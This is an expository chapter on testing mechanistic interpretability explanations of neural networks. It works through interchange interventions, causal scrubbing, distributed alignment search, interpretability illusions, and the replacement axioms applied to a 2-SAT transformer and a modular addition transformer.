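The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction of the new answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it with two inputs. The model runs on a base input, except that one internal variable takes the value it would have on a source input. Suppose the claim is that a location L in the network holds a + b. One test takes five steps:

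1. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input, for which the network normally answers 6.
2. Take (4, 5, 7) as the source input, for which a + b is 9.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input with its intermediate variable set to 9. It adds c, which is still 3, and predicts 12.
4. Run the network on the source input and record the activation at L.
5. Run the network on the base input, overwrite L with the recorded activation, and check whether the answer is 12.

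Many other answers would show that L affects the total, but only 12 fits the claim. The table lists the expected answers if L holds something else, for this source input and another.

| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 10 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 13 | 11 |
| b + c | 13 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 13 |

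With the source (4, 5, 7), an answer of 9 could mean that L holds either a or b. The source (2, 4, 7) gives a different answer for every row, so it is better if the investigator wants to learn something from a failure.

Neither source can rule out that L holds a and b as two separate numbers, which the network adds later, because copying both numbers has the same effect on the answer as copying their sum. The investigator can look for separate numbers by testing smaller parts of L. If some part transfers a alone, the answer with the second source will be 7.

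A match on one pair of inputs is weak evidence, so investigators repeat the test on many pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If 460 of 500 interventions match, the IIA is 92 per cent. This score needs to be compared with the network's ordinary accuracy on the task and with the score of an intervention that has no effect. An intervention with no effect still matches whenever the algorithm predicts no change, so it scores 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task where half the swaps should change the answer.

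### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The idea is that someone can translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and that interventions have matching effects on both:

translation of network(base, L set to h) = algorithm(base, variable set to translation of h)

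In the example, h is the activation at L on the source input, and it translates to 9. Running the network with h in place and running the algorithm with 9 in place both give 12. In the strictest version, the network and the algorithm must agree for every possible intervention on the algorithm's variables, including interventions on several variables at once.

Nobody can check every intervention on a large network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that the model produces, as interchange interventions do. Even then, an investigator tests only a sample of input pairs. High IIA therefore supports the claimed correspondence on those pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction, as *PLOT* (2026) points out.

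### Searching for the right subspace

In early studies, researchers had to guess where in the model each variable was. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong locations may miss a structure that is there. The search is even harder when a variable is spread over several neurons.

Suppose two neurons together hold a + b and c in this form:

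neuron 1 = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

neuron 2 = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c

Later layers compute the answer as 1.4 × neuron 1 + 0.2 × neuron 2, which equals a + b + c. The activations are (4.2, 0.6) for the base input (1, 2, 3) and (11, 3) for the source input (4, 5, 7). Swapping neuron 1 gives an answer of 15.52, and swapping neuron 2 gives 6.48. Neither is near 12, the answer the hypothesis predicts, so an investigator who tested only single neurons would reject a correct hypothesis. Swapping only the amount of activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives activations of (7.8, 5.4) and an answer of 12.

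Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from data. The investigator chooses a layer and a number of directions, and the method starts from a random guess. For each pair of inputs, it computes a patched activation:

h_patched = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of V are the directions, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The formula replaces the part of the activation that lies along them and leaves the rest unchanged. The method then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts V by gradient descent to make the two agree more often, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The investigator then measures IIA on pairs that the search didn't use.

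### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and check whether the model gives the predicted new answer. In causal scrubbing, they replace an activation with one that is equivalent under the hypothesis, which should leave the behaviour unchanged. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced this method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022.

Suppose the hypothesis is that L holds a + b and the network then adds c. When the network runs on (1, 2, 3), the experimenter can replace L's activation with its activation on any other input where a + b = 3, such as (0, 3, 8). The path that carries c can take its activation from any input where c = 3, such as (6, 1, 3). A component with no role in the hypothesis can take its activation from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 6.

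The method starts at the output and works back towards the input, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It then measures the model's loss, a number that is higher when its predictions are worse. For its bracket experiment, Redwood Research reports the share of performance that survives:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

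The model in this experiment was a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads pass all the important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. A second claim specified which inputs the first two heads depend on, and a third claim did the same for the third head.

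| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| First claim and inputs to the pair | 88% |
| First claim and inputs to the third head | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements. The full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. A score of 72 per cent means that the scrubbed model had about 28 per cent of the loss that comes from shuffling the labels. The normal model's loss was only 0.0003, so the hypothesis is partly right but leaves out a good deal.

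A second experiment tested the usual account of how induction heads continue a repeated sequence. On web text selected because induction was likely to help, a simple version recovered 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance. Redwood Research then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow information about the current token to pass through the first layer, and account for three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens. The revised hypothesis recovered 86 per cent.

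Some of that gain is automatic, because each path added to a hypothesis reduces the number of replacements. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as a single step allows no harmful replacement and recovers everything, just as a circuit containing the whole model is perfectly faithful. Still, the low score for the simple account of induction revealed omissions that were easy to miss because the account was plausible.

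In a later review, one of the method's developers said that explanations of non-toy models had never been very faithful, and that these negative results led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. A commenter replied that the method had been used successfully on small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic, whose published explanation held up quite well.

The method can also be too strict, because it swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value of a variable. It therefore can't handle a continuous quantity for which "nearly equal" would be good enough. It can be too lenient when two properties always occur together in the data, because it then can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can even score better by leaving out components that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

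### Different steps with the same output

Quicksort and mergesort sort a list in different ways but always return the same result. Functions that give the same output for every input are extensionally equivalent. If we hypothesize only that some part of a network sorts a list, either procedure would pass a test of that hypothesis.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests from 2023 on small synthetic programs, one of which added four digits in a fixed order. The tests included a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order had a scrubbed error of 0, as did the same order with the first two digits swapped. Orders with different intermediate sums had higher errors, and shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2. Causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish between algorithms with the same final output if the hypothesis includes the intermediate variables on which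 they differ, but it can't detect differences within a single step.

Splitting a step into smaller ones makes the test more informative, but the hypothesis always leaves the details below some level unspecified. Two procedures may also agree on every tested input but disagree on others. For example, a network that passes the test on lists of ten numbers may not sort longer lists.

A more serious defect arises when a hypothesis gives wrong outputs and still passes. Suppose a program adds a list of digits and then mistakenly adds 2. The last digit is always 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis says that the program ignores it. Causal scrubbing then replaces the last digit at random:

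| Real last digit | Digit after scrubbing | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing, and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Scrubbing reduces the error on some inputs and increases it on others, and these changes cancel out. This can happen only when the original program makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't reduce the error of a perfect program.

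*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at each input separately, which reveals the problem. Comparing the scrubbed answers with the model's normal answers, instead of the correct ones, would also reveal it, because half of the scrubbed answers differ from the normal ones.

### Patches that open an unused path

A subspace found by DAS can control the answer even though the network doesn't normally use it to do so. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can follow from simple geometry. The misleading direction is the sum of two others:

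v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Activity along the disconnected direction varies with the feature but does not affect any later component. Activity along the dormant direction does affect later components, but it is normally the same whatever the feature's value.

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make the model answer "Paris". The activations are therefore (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Italy. Patching from France into Italy along the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the answer changes to "Paris". In normal runs neither number passes the country on to later layers, even though the experiment seems to have found where the network stores it. Copying the whole activation from France into Italy would not have changed the answer.

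Makelov and colleagues report a case of this in the name task. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 that appeared to carry the position of a name, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the known circuit. They also link the effect to factual recall, where editing a layer's weights can change a fact the model recalls by activating a dormant path, even if the layer never stored that fact. This may explain why the location of a fact is a poor predictor of where editing works.

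They still accept the search as a method. In the same task, they found another direction for name position and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider the residual stream a safer place to search than the inside of an MLP layer, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output.

To detect a misleading direction, researchers split it into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't, then patch along only the part that does. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that this check can reject a direction that both sides of the dispute consider genuine.

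One example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third, so the third unit carries the signal to the output. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Patching only along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8, so 80 per cent of the effect disappears. The proposed definition therefore classifies the third unit's direction as an illusion, even though it is genuine.

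Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The directions in MLP layers had an IIA between 0.0 and 4.2 per cent, while the model solved the name task 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the drop in logit difference, which can be large even if the answer rarely changes. Wu and colleagues regard 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own work on the language model Alpaca had found an IIA of around 85 per cent, even on inputs unlike those used in the search.

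They also argue that the effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that interchange interventions by construction use differences that real inputs produce. The result can still be unrealistic. In their copying example, the first and third numbers are equal in every natural activation, but patching the third unit produces (1, 0, 5).

The dispute is partly about what the explanation is for. Any direction that works reliably is enough for controlling the model, but the claim that the model relies on that direction needs evidence about how the model normally reaches the answer. The low IIA counts against the particular directions found in GPT-2, but it doesn't remove the general risk that a direction works through a route the model doesn't normally use. In Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways, most successes of optimised pronoun directions came from such routes.

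### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. A network might store a variable in a more complicated form, which a more flexible search could find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a search with unlimited flexibility can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, so passing the test wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses.

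A flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. The proof assumes that every input produces a different activation in each layer, so the map can, in principle, identify the input. It also assumes that some activation in each layer can produce each possible answer. A network may never compute a + b, but some activation still makes it answer 12, and the map can make the swap produce that activation. The remaining conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough neurons in a suitable order to match the algorithm's variables.

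Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it from limited data. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. Linear maps found the intermediate answers in the early layers but did much worse in the third layer. Non-linear maps scored near the maximum in all three. With untrained networks, the most flexible map still exceeded 80 per cent IIA.

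The next experiment used the name task and Pythia, a family of open language models. The claimed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100 per cent IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. These untrained models couldn't have been following the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

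Some searches failed despite the theorem. One hypothesis for the equality task was that the network copies the first vector and computes everything else later. Even the non-linear map scored only about 50 per cent on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map scored over 99 per cent on those 1,000. It had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not to fit the larger one.

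Probes can also learn to solve a task by themselves, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random labels. Interventions improve on probing by testing what the network uses, but only if the map that translates between the network and the algorithm is too simple to solve the task by itself.

### Many explanations of one small network

Limits on the map don't guarantee that only one algorithm will pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to test nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as these:

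(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, meaning ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. They found 159 correspondences with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

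Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect correspondences rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

The circuit figures probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues counted any circuit that could compute XOR on its own, which shows that the network contains such a circuit but not that it relies on it. They also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so two might differ only by an unnecessary neuron. The completeness and minimality tests could eliminate some of these circuits. The 159 correspondences are harder to dismiss, because they passed an intervention test and the count excluded any that formed part of a larger one.

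One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. If two explanations predict the same effects for every intervention an engineer cares about, the engineer can use either. A network may also do the same thing in more than one way. Wu and colleagues give the example of computing x as x − x + x, where a single calculation contains two copies of the input. But someone who claims the model relies on one algorithm rather than another needs evidence that distinguishes the two.

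Another reply is that networks with a few neurons may tell us little about language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that someone would have to show why the problem would disappear in larger networks. In one such network, which recognised handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Restrictions that make the test informative

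The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, IIA with a linear map rose roughly as the model got better at the name task, and came close to 100 per cent only after full training. A flexible non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The linear score therefore reflects something about what the model learned. The restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, so a failed linear search doesn't show that the variable is absent. Linear maps also still allow some false successes. Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions are linear, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found linear IIA above the model's own accuracy.

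Testing on held-out inputs guards against memorisation. The original tests on the name task used new sentences, but these could contain names from the search. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the search and the test, even complex maps could no longer align the untrained model with the algorithm. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100 per cent, and a linear map did reasonably well. The new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't. This works only if the new inputs remove any regularity the map could use. A map that had learned some feature of the sentence templates could still pass with new names.

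Investigators can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained network, the algorithm comes from the search. A low score rules out that explanation, but the trained network's result could still come from a dormant path that training created. To check for this, investigators can patch the whole component that contains the subspace and see whether doing so has any effect in the direction the claim predicts.

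An IIA of 95 per cent for "a + b first" is weak evidence for that algorithm if "b + c first" also scores 95 per cent at some other location. Investigators should list the plausible alternatives, choose input pairs on which their predictions differ, and run the same search for each, with the same kind of map. This assumes that the right algorithm is on the list, and there is no systematic method for choosing the candidates. If several pass, intervening on two variables at once may distinguish them, since an algorithm has to predict the combined effect as well as each effect alone.

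## Replacing components with their written explanations, singly and together

In an interchange intervention, the network's own parts still do all the computing. In a more demanding test, an investigator writes the claimed function of each part as a small program, replaces the part with that program, and checks whether the network still gives the same answers. Replacing one part at a time tests each explanation separately, and replacing several consecutive parts tests whether the explanations also work together. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions of this kind, which they call axioms, and checked them on two small transformers.

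### Translating between activations and symbols

A network computes with vectors, but a written explanation uses symbols such as "x₁ or not x₂", so the test must translate in both directions. The investigator divides the network into n steps and writes one program for each, g₁ to gₙ. After step i, an abstraction map αᵢ turns the network's activation into a symbol, much as a probe does, and a concretisation map γᵢ turns a symbol back into an activation. The investigator also has to supply both maps for every step.

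Let xᵢ be the network's activation after step i on an ordinary run, with x₀ as the input. Let sᵢ be the symbol that the programs reach after step i when they start from the input and run without the network, so that s₀ = α₀(x₀) and sᵢ = gᵢ(sᵢ₋₁). Finally, let Rᵢ be the rest of the network after step i, so that Rᵢ(xᵢ) is the normal answer. The four conditions are:

| Condition | In words | Formula |
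|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Program i, given the network's real state before step i, produces the symbol found in the network after it | gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) = αᵢ(xᵢ) |
| Prefix equivalence | The first i programs, running on their own, arrive at that same symbol | sᵢ = αᵢ(xᵢ) |
| Component replaceability | With program i in place of step i, the network gives its normal answer | Rᵢ(γᵢ(gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)))) = Rᵢ(xᵢ) |
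| Prefix replaceability | With the first i programs in place of the first i steps, the network gives its normal answer | Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = Rᵢ(xᵢ) |

Component equivalence tests each part separately, on inputs it actually receives. Component replaceability also checks that later parts respond properly to the output of the program that replaces the part. The two prefix conditions test whether the programs work together, because each program has to use the output of the earlier ones. As Palumbo and colleagues point out, interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers, whereas the equivalence conditions also compare intermediate values.

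An explanation is ε-accurate if every condition holds at every step for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. To estimate ε, the investigator runs the test on n inputs and counts the violations. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which is the error rate at which that few violations or fewer would occur only 5 per cent of the time. If there are no violations, this rate solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n. For 80,000 inputs, it is 0.0000374. The bound accounts for sampling error, but it applies only to inputs of the kind sampled.

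### How errors build up

Passing component equivalence at every step doesn't guarantee prefix equivalence. Suppose each program is wrong on at most a share ε₀ of inputs when it gets the network's real state. The chain of programs can be wrong after step i only if it was already wrong after step i − 1, or if program i makes a mistake of its own. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so:

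error after i steps ≤ error after i − 1 steps + ε₀

Repeating this from the first step gives an error bound of iε₀ after i components. With an error of 2 per cent per component, the bound is 10 per cent after 5 components and 100 per cent after 50, which any error rate would satisfy. If the errors were independent, the chain would be wrong on 9.6 per cent of inputs after 5 components and 64 per cent after 50.

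Even this weak bound does not follow for replaceability. For example, suppose a network receives a number from 1 to 4, adds 10 to it, and reports whether the result is odd. A false explanation describes the first step as "add 20" and the second as "answer 'odd' for 11 and 13, and 'even' for everything else".

| What the tester replaces | Result for input 1 | Wrong answers over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
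| First step only | 21, so "odd" | 0 |
| Second step only | 11, so "odd" | 0 |
| Both steps | 21, so "even" | 2 |

Each program passes component replaceability perfectly, yet together they get half the inputs wrong. The first program's mistake doesn't change the output of the real second step, because 11 and 21 are both odd, but it does change the output of the second program. Palumbo and colleagues can derive the iε₀ bound for replaceability only if γ exactly reverses α and every step of the network is invertible, meaning that different inputs to a step always give different outputs. A step that checks for odd numbers is not invertible, and neither are most steps that reduce a lot of information to a single answer.

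### A transformer that solves logic problems

The first of the two transformers solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses with two conditions each, such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. The model correctly classified 99.76 per cent of test formulas.

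They divide the model's computation into three steps. The first seems to parse the text into clauses. At the second variable of each clause, the first layer attends mostly to that variable and the one before it, and the second layer then attends mostly to those ten positions. The next step, which runs up to the neurons of the second MLP layer, evaluates the formula. Only 34 of the 512 neurons matter to the verdict, and all 34 make "satisfiable" more likely. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and each of these neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, so the model seems to try all the assignments at once. The third step is a logical OR, which answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

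For the parser's maps, Palumbo and colleagues computed a standard vector for each possible clause. α₁ finds the standard vector most similar to the activation, and γ₁ writes the standard vectors into the network, with average activations at all other positions. For the neurons, α₂ counts an activation above 0.5 as active. γ₂ sets active neurons to 2 and all others to 0, and replaces the attention layer's contribution with its average.

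Each neuron has two written descriptions. The simpler one lists assignments, any of which is enough to activate the neuron. The other is a small decision tree, which allows exceptions. For example, the simple description of neuron 36 is "TTFFF satisfies the formula", where T and F are the values of x₀ to x₄ in order. Its tree is "TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not".

| Step | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |
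|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 | 0.0418 |
| Neurons, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Neurons, simple lists | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.00290 | 0.00290 |
| OR, following the trees | 0.00433 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 | 0.0128 |
| OR, following the lists | 0.00433 | 0.00290 | 0.00433 | 0.00290 |

The parser's symbols matched on every test formula, yet putting the parsing program into the model changed about 4 per cent of verdicts. The standard vectors and averages must therefore lack some information that affects the verdict. The missing information may include traces of earlier clauses and whatever the first layer writes at the colon that ends each formula. The perfect match also depends on treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If order counts, ε rises to 0.849. Ignoring order is reasonable because the two clauses mean the same and the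 second layer treats them almost alike, but the investigator has to state that choice.

### Two descriptions that disagree about the inside

The trees describe the neurons better than the simple lists do when judged by equivalence, with an ε of 0.182 against 0.309. Both figures look high because a formula counts as a failure if even one of the 34 predictions is wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the error per neuron would be about 0.6 per cent for the trees and 1.1 per cent for the lists. But the simple lists do better on replaceability, because they preserve the verdict more faithfully.

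Together, the simple lists in the published descriptions include all 32 assignments, so "some neuron is active" means "some assignment satisfies the formula", which is the definition of satisfiability. These programs always give the correct verdict when run from start to finish, so they disagree with the model only when the model is wrong. This is why the ε of 0.00290, or 0.29 per cent, is close to the model's error rate of 0.24 per cent. Any other correct method of solving 2-SAT would have agreed with the model just as often.

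In the trees, by contrast, two of the assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT, never count as a reason for a neuron to be active. If TFTFF is the only assignment that satisfies a formula, the trees predict that no neuron is active, so the verdict is incorrectly "unsatisfiable". The trees describe the typical behaviour of single neurons more accurately but miss cases that the neurons cover together.

An investigator who judged by verdicts alone would choose the simple lists, which on nearly a third of formulas are wrong about which neurons are active. Those errors would matter to someone who wants to edit a neuron and predict the result, though they might not matter to someone who only wants to know that the model checks assignments.

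### The raised activation value

The replacement test on the neurons also depends on a number the investigators chose. α₂ counts a neuron as active from 0.5 upward, but γ₂ sets every active neuron to 2. When Palumbo and colleagues dropped this amplification, the share of changed verdicts rose from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the trees and from 0.00290 to 0.135 for the lists.

Each neuron adds at least 2.9 times its activation to the score for "satisfiable", while the attention layer can lower that score by almost 6. A single neuron with an activation of 0.5 may add only 1.45, which is too little to change the model's answer. At 2 it adds at least 5.8, which Palumbo and colleagues report is enough. In ordinary runs, activations often stay below 2 and several neurons respond to the same formula, so the answer depends on the sum of moderate activations, whereas with the amplified replacement one neuron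 can determine it alone.

The raised value makes the final step behave like the OR in the explanation, although it actually computes a weighted sum. This is a mild form of the problem of unnatural activations. Component equivalence gives better evidence for the OR because it doesn't change the model's activations. On all but about 0.4 per cent of formulas, the model answered "satisfiable" exactly when at least one of its neurons was above 0.5. "OR" therefore summarizes well when the model answers "satisfiable", but not how strongly each neuron has to respond for it to do so.

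### What the prefix tests add

To see how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues made the parsing program in their explanation replace each clause with a random one 1 per cent of the time. With ten clauses per formula, about 9.6 per cent of formulas (1 − 0.99¹⁰) then contain at least one mistake. The table gives ε before and after this change, using the decision trees.

| Condition | Parser | Neurons | OR |
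|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 → 0.0942 | 0.182 → 0.182 | 0.00433 → 0.00433 |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 → 0.0955 | 0.182 → 0.212 | 0.0128 → 0.0315 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 → 0.0581 | 0.0128 → 0.0128 | 0.00433 → 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 → 0.0583 | 0.0128 → 0.0312 | 0.0128 → 0.0318 |

The component tests detect the damage at the parser, where it occurs. They don't show its effect on later steps, because each test gives the next program a correct state from the real network. Only the prefix tests show that the error in the final verdict more than doubles.

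Component results can also make an explanation look worse than it is. After the damage, the three component errors add up to a worst case of 28 per cent for the final verdict, but the measured error is about 3 per cent. A wrong prediction for one neuron rarely changes whether any neuron is active, so most of the earlier mistakes don't affect the result of the last step. With only three steps, the example can't show which effect would dominate in a deep network.

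### Rounding and the modular addition model

The second transformer adds two numbers and drops multiples of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues had published an explanation of it in 2023, which has three steps:

1. The model represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, for five values of w that are all multiples of 2π/113.
2. It combines these into cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
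3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c), adds up the results for the five values of w, and chooses the c with the largest total. All five cosines reach 1 when c is the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues' evidence resembled the two component conditions. Palumbo and colleagues added the prefix conditions, using linear maps for α and γ, and found no violations (ε = 0.000335).

That verdict depends on what counts as equal, because the intermediate values are continuous. For the first step, Palumbo and colleagues rounded to three decimal places. For the second, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed, in the network and in the explanation. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the replaceability results did not change, but ε for both equivalence conditions went from almost 0 to 1, so the explanation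 failed on practically every input.

Rounding is a crude comparison because it treats 0.349 and 0.351 as different (0.3 and 0.4) but 0.251 and 0.349 as the same. All ten sines and cosines also have to match at once. Still, if each value were off by only 0.002, rounding would cause mismatches on roughly a fifth of inputs, not all of them. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent the claimed values exactly. The explanation passes under their looser definition of equality, but that definition turns the equivalence test for this step into another test of downstream effects, which replaceability already measures. The explanation is therefore well supported as a substitute for the model's steps, but less well supported as a description of the intermediate values.

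### Translations that do too much

The maps α and γ matter as much as the programs, because they could perform part of the computation, as flexible maps did for untrained networks. Palumbo and colleagues note that limiting both to linear maps even lets the conditions distinguish between some algorithms that give the same output for every input.

Some recent systems instead learn both maps with language models, using English as the symbols. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activation, and another turns the description back into a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the second model as a copy of the original network, cut off after the layer that produced the activation, with a learned linear map and constant on top. Training rewards the pair for producing a vector that points in nearly the same direction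 as the original activation.

A second model can rebuild a vector well from a false description if the description contains enough clues. A good rebuild therefore resembles a passed replacement test without showing that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure mainly as a sign that the writing and rebuilding process worked, not that the descriptions were good.

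*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It also compares the score of the reconstructor trained with the describer to that of an independent reconstructor. If the description's ordinary meaning is informative, the independent reconstructor should also be able to use the description.

### Programs in place of attention heads

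The 2-SAT and addition models are tiny, and their tasks have exact answers. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried written replacements in ordinary language models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head attends in simple children's stories and asked it for a Python program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text. They then scored each program on held-out stories:

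IoU = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives them 1, 0 and 0, the smaller weights for each token add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 0.54. The best available program for each head scored an average of 69 per cent in GPT-2, 74 per cent in TinyLlama and 79 per cent in Llama-3B. That program was usually written for a different head (in 95.8 per cent of cases in GPT-2). This suggests that many programs capture a pattern common to several heads more than the particular function of one.

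Hayes and colleagues next used the programs to replace many heads at once, starting with the best-fitting heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. When the programs came from the wrong category, replacing just the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads raised it by over 1,000 per cent, so the models' performance depends on what the programs do.

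Zeroing the same heads is a harder baseline to beat. The programs did better than zeroing at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama they had no advantage until about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads replaced mostly attend to the opening token and contribute little. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models still performed adequately with programs in 30 to 40 per cent of their heads. But GPT-2 did nearly as well when the same heads were removed, up to about half of them, so its benchmark scores are very little evidence for the programs.

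These programs also explain only where each head attends, and the original weights still determine what it copies from there. Each program reads the raw text, not another program's output, so unlike the prefix conditions, the experiment doesn't test a chain of explanations.

### Explaining how the parts combine

Writing an explanation as programs can expose gaps before anyone runs a test. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how their conditions would apply to the name circuit in GPT-2 small but didn't carry out the evaluation, because the published account is incomplete. It doesn't settle whether the S-inhibition heads pass on a name, a position or both, nor how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job. (When heads are redundant, the tester would also have to replace them simultaneously.)

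Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make closing the second gap a general requirement. They represent a model as a graph and explain it with annotations. Each annotation consists of a piece of the graph, a hypothesis about what that piece does, and evidence for the hypothesis. A leaf annotation explains one piece. A composition annotation explains how annotated pieces combine, and it needs its own evidence.

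Their example is a model of disease risk in which one part computes a factor for age and another computes a factor for blood pressure. If the factors are 2 and 3, the result is 5 if the model adds them, 6 if it multiplies them, and something else if the two interact. Even perfect explanations of both parts don't show how the model combines the factors. In the 2-SAT model, the OR serves as a composition annotation, and component equivalence is the evidence for it.

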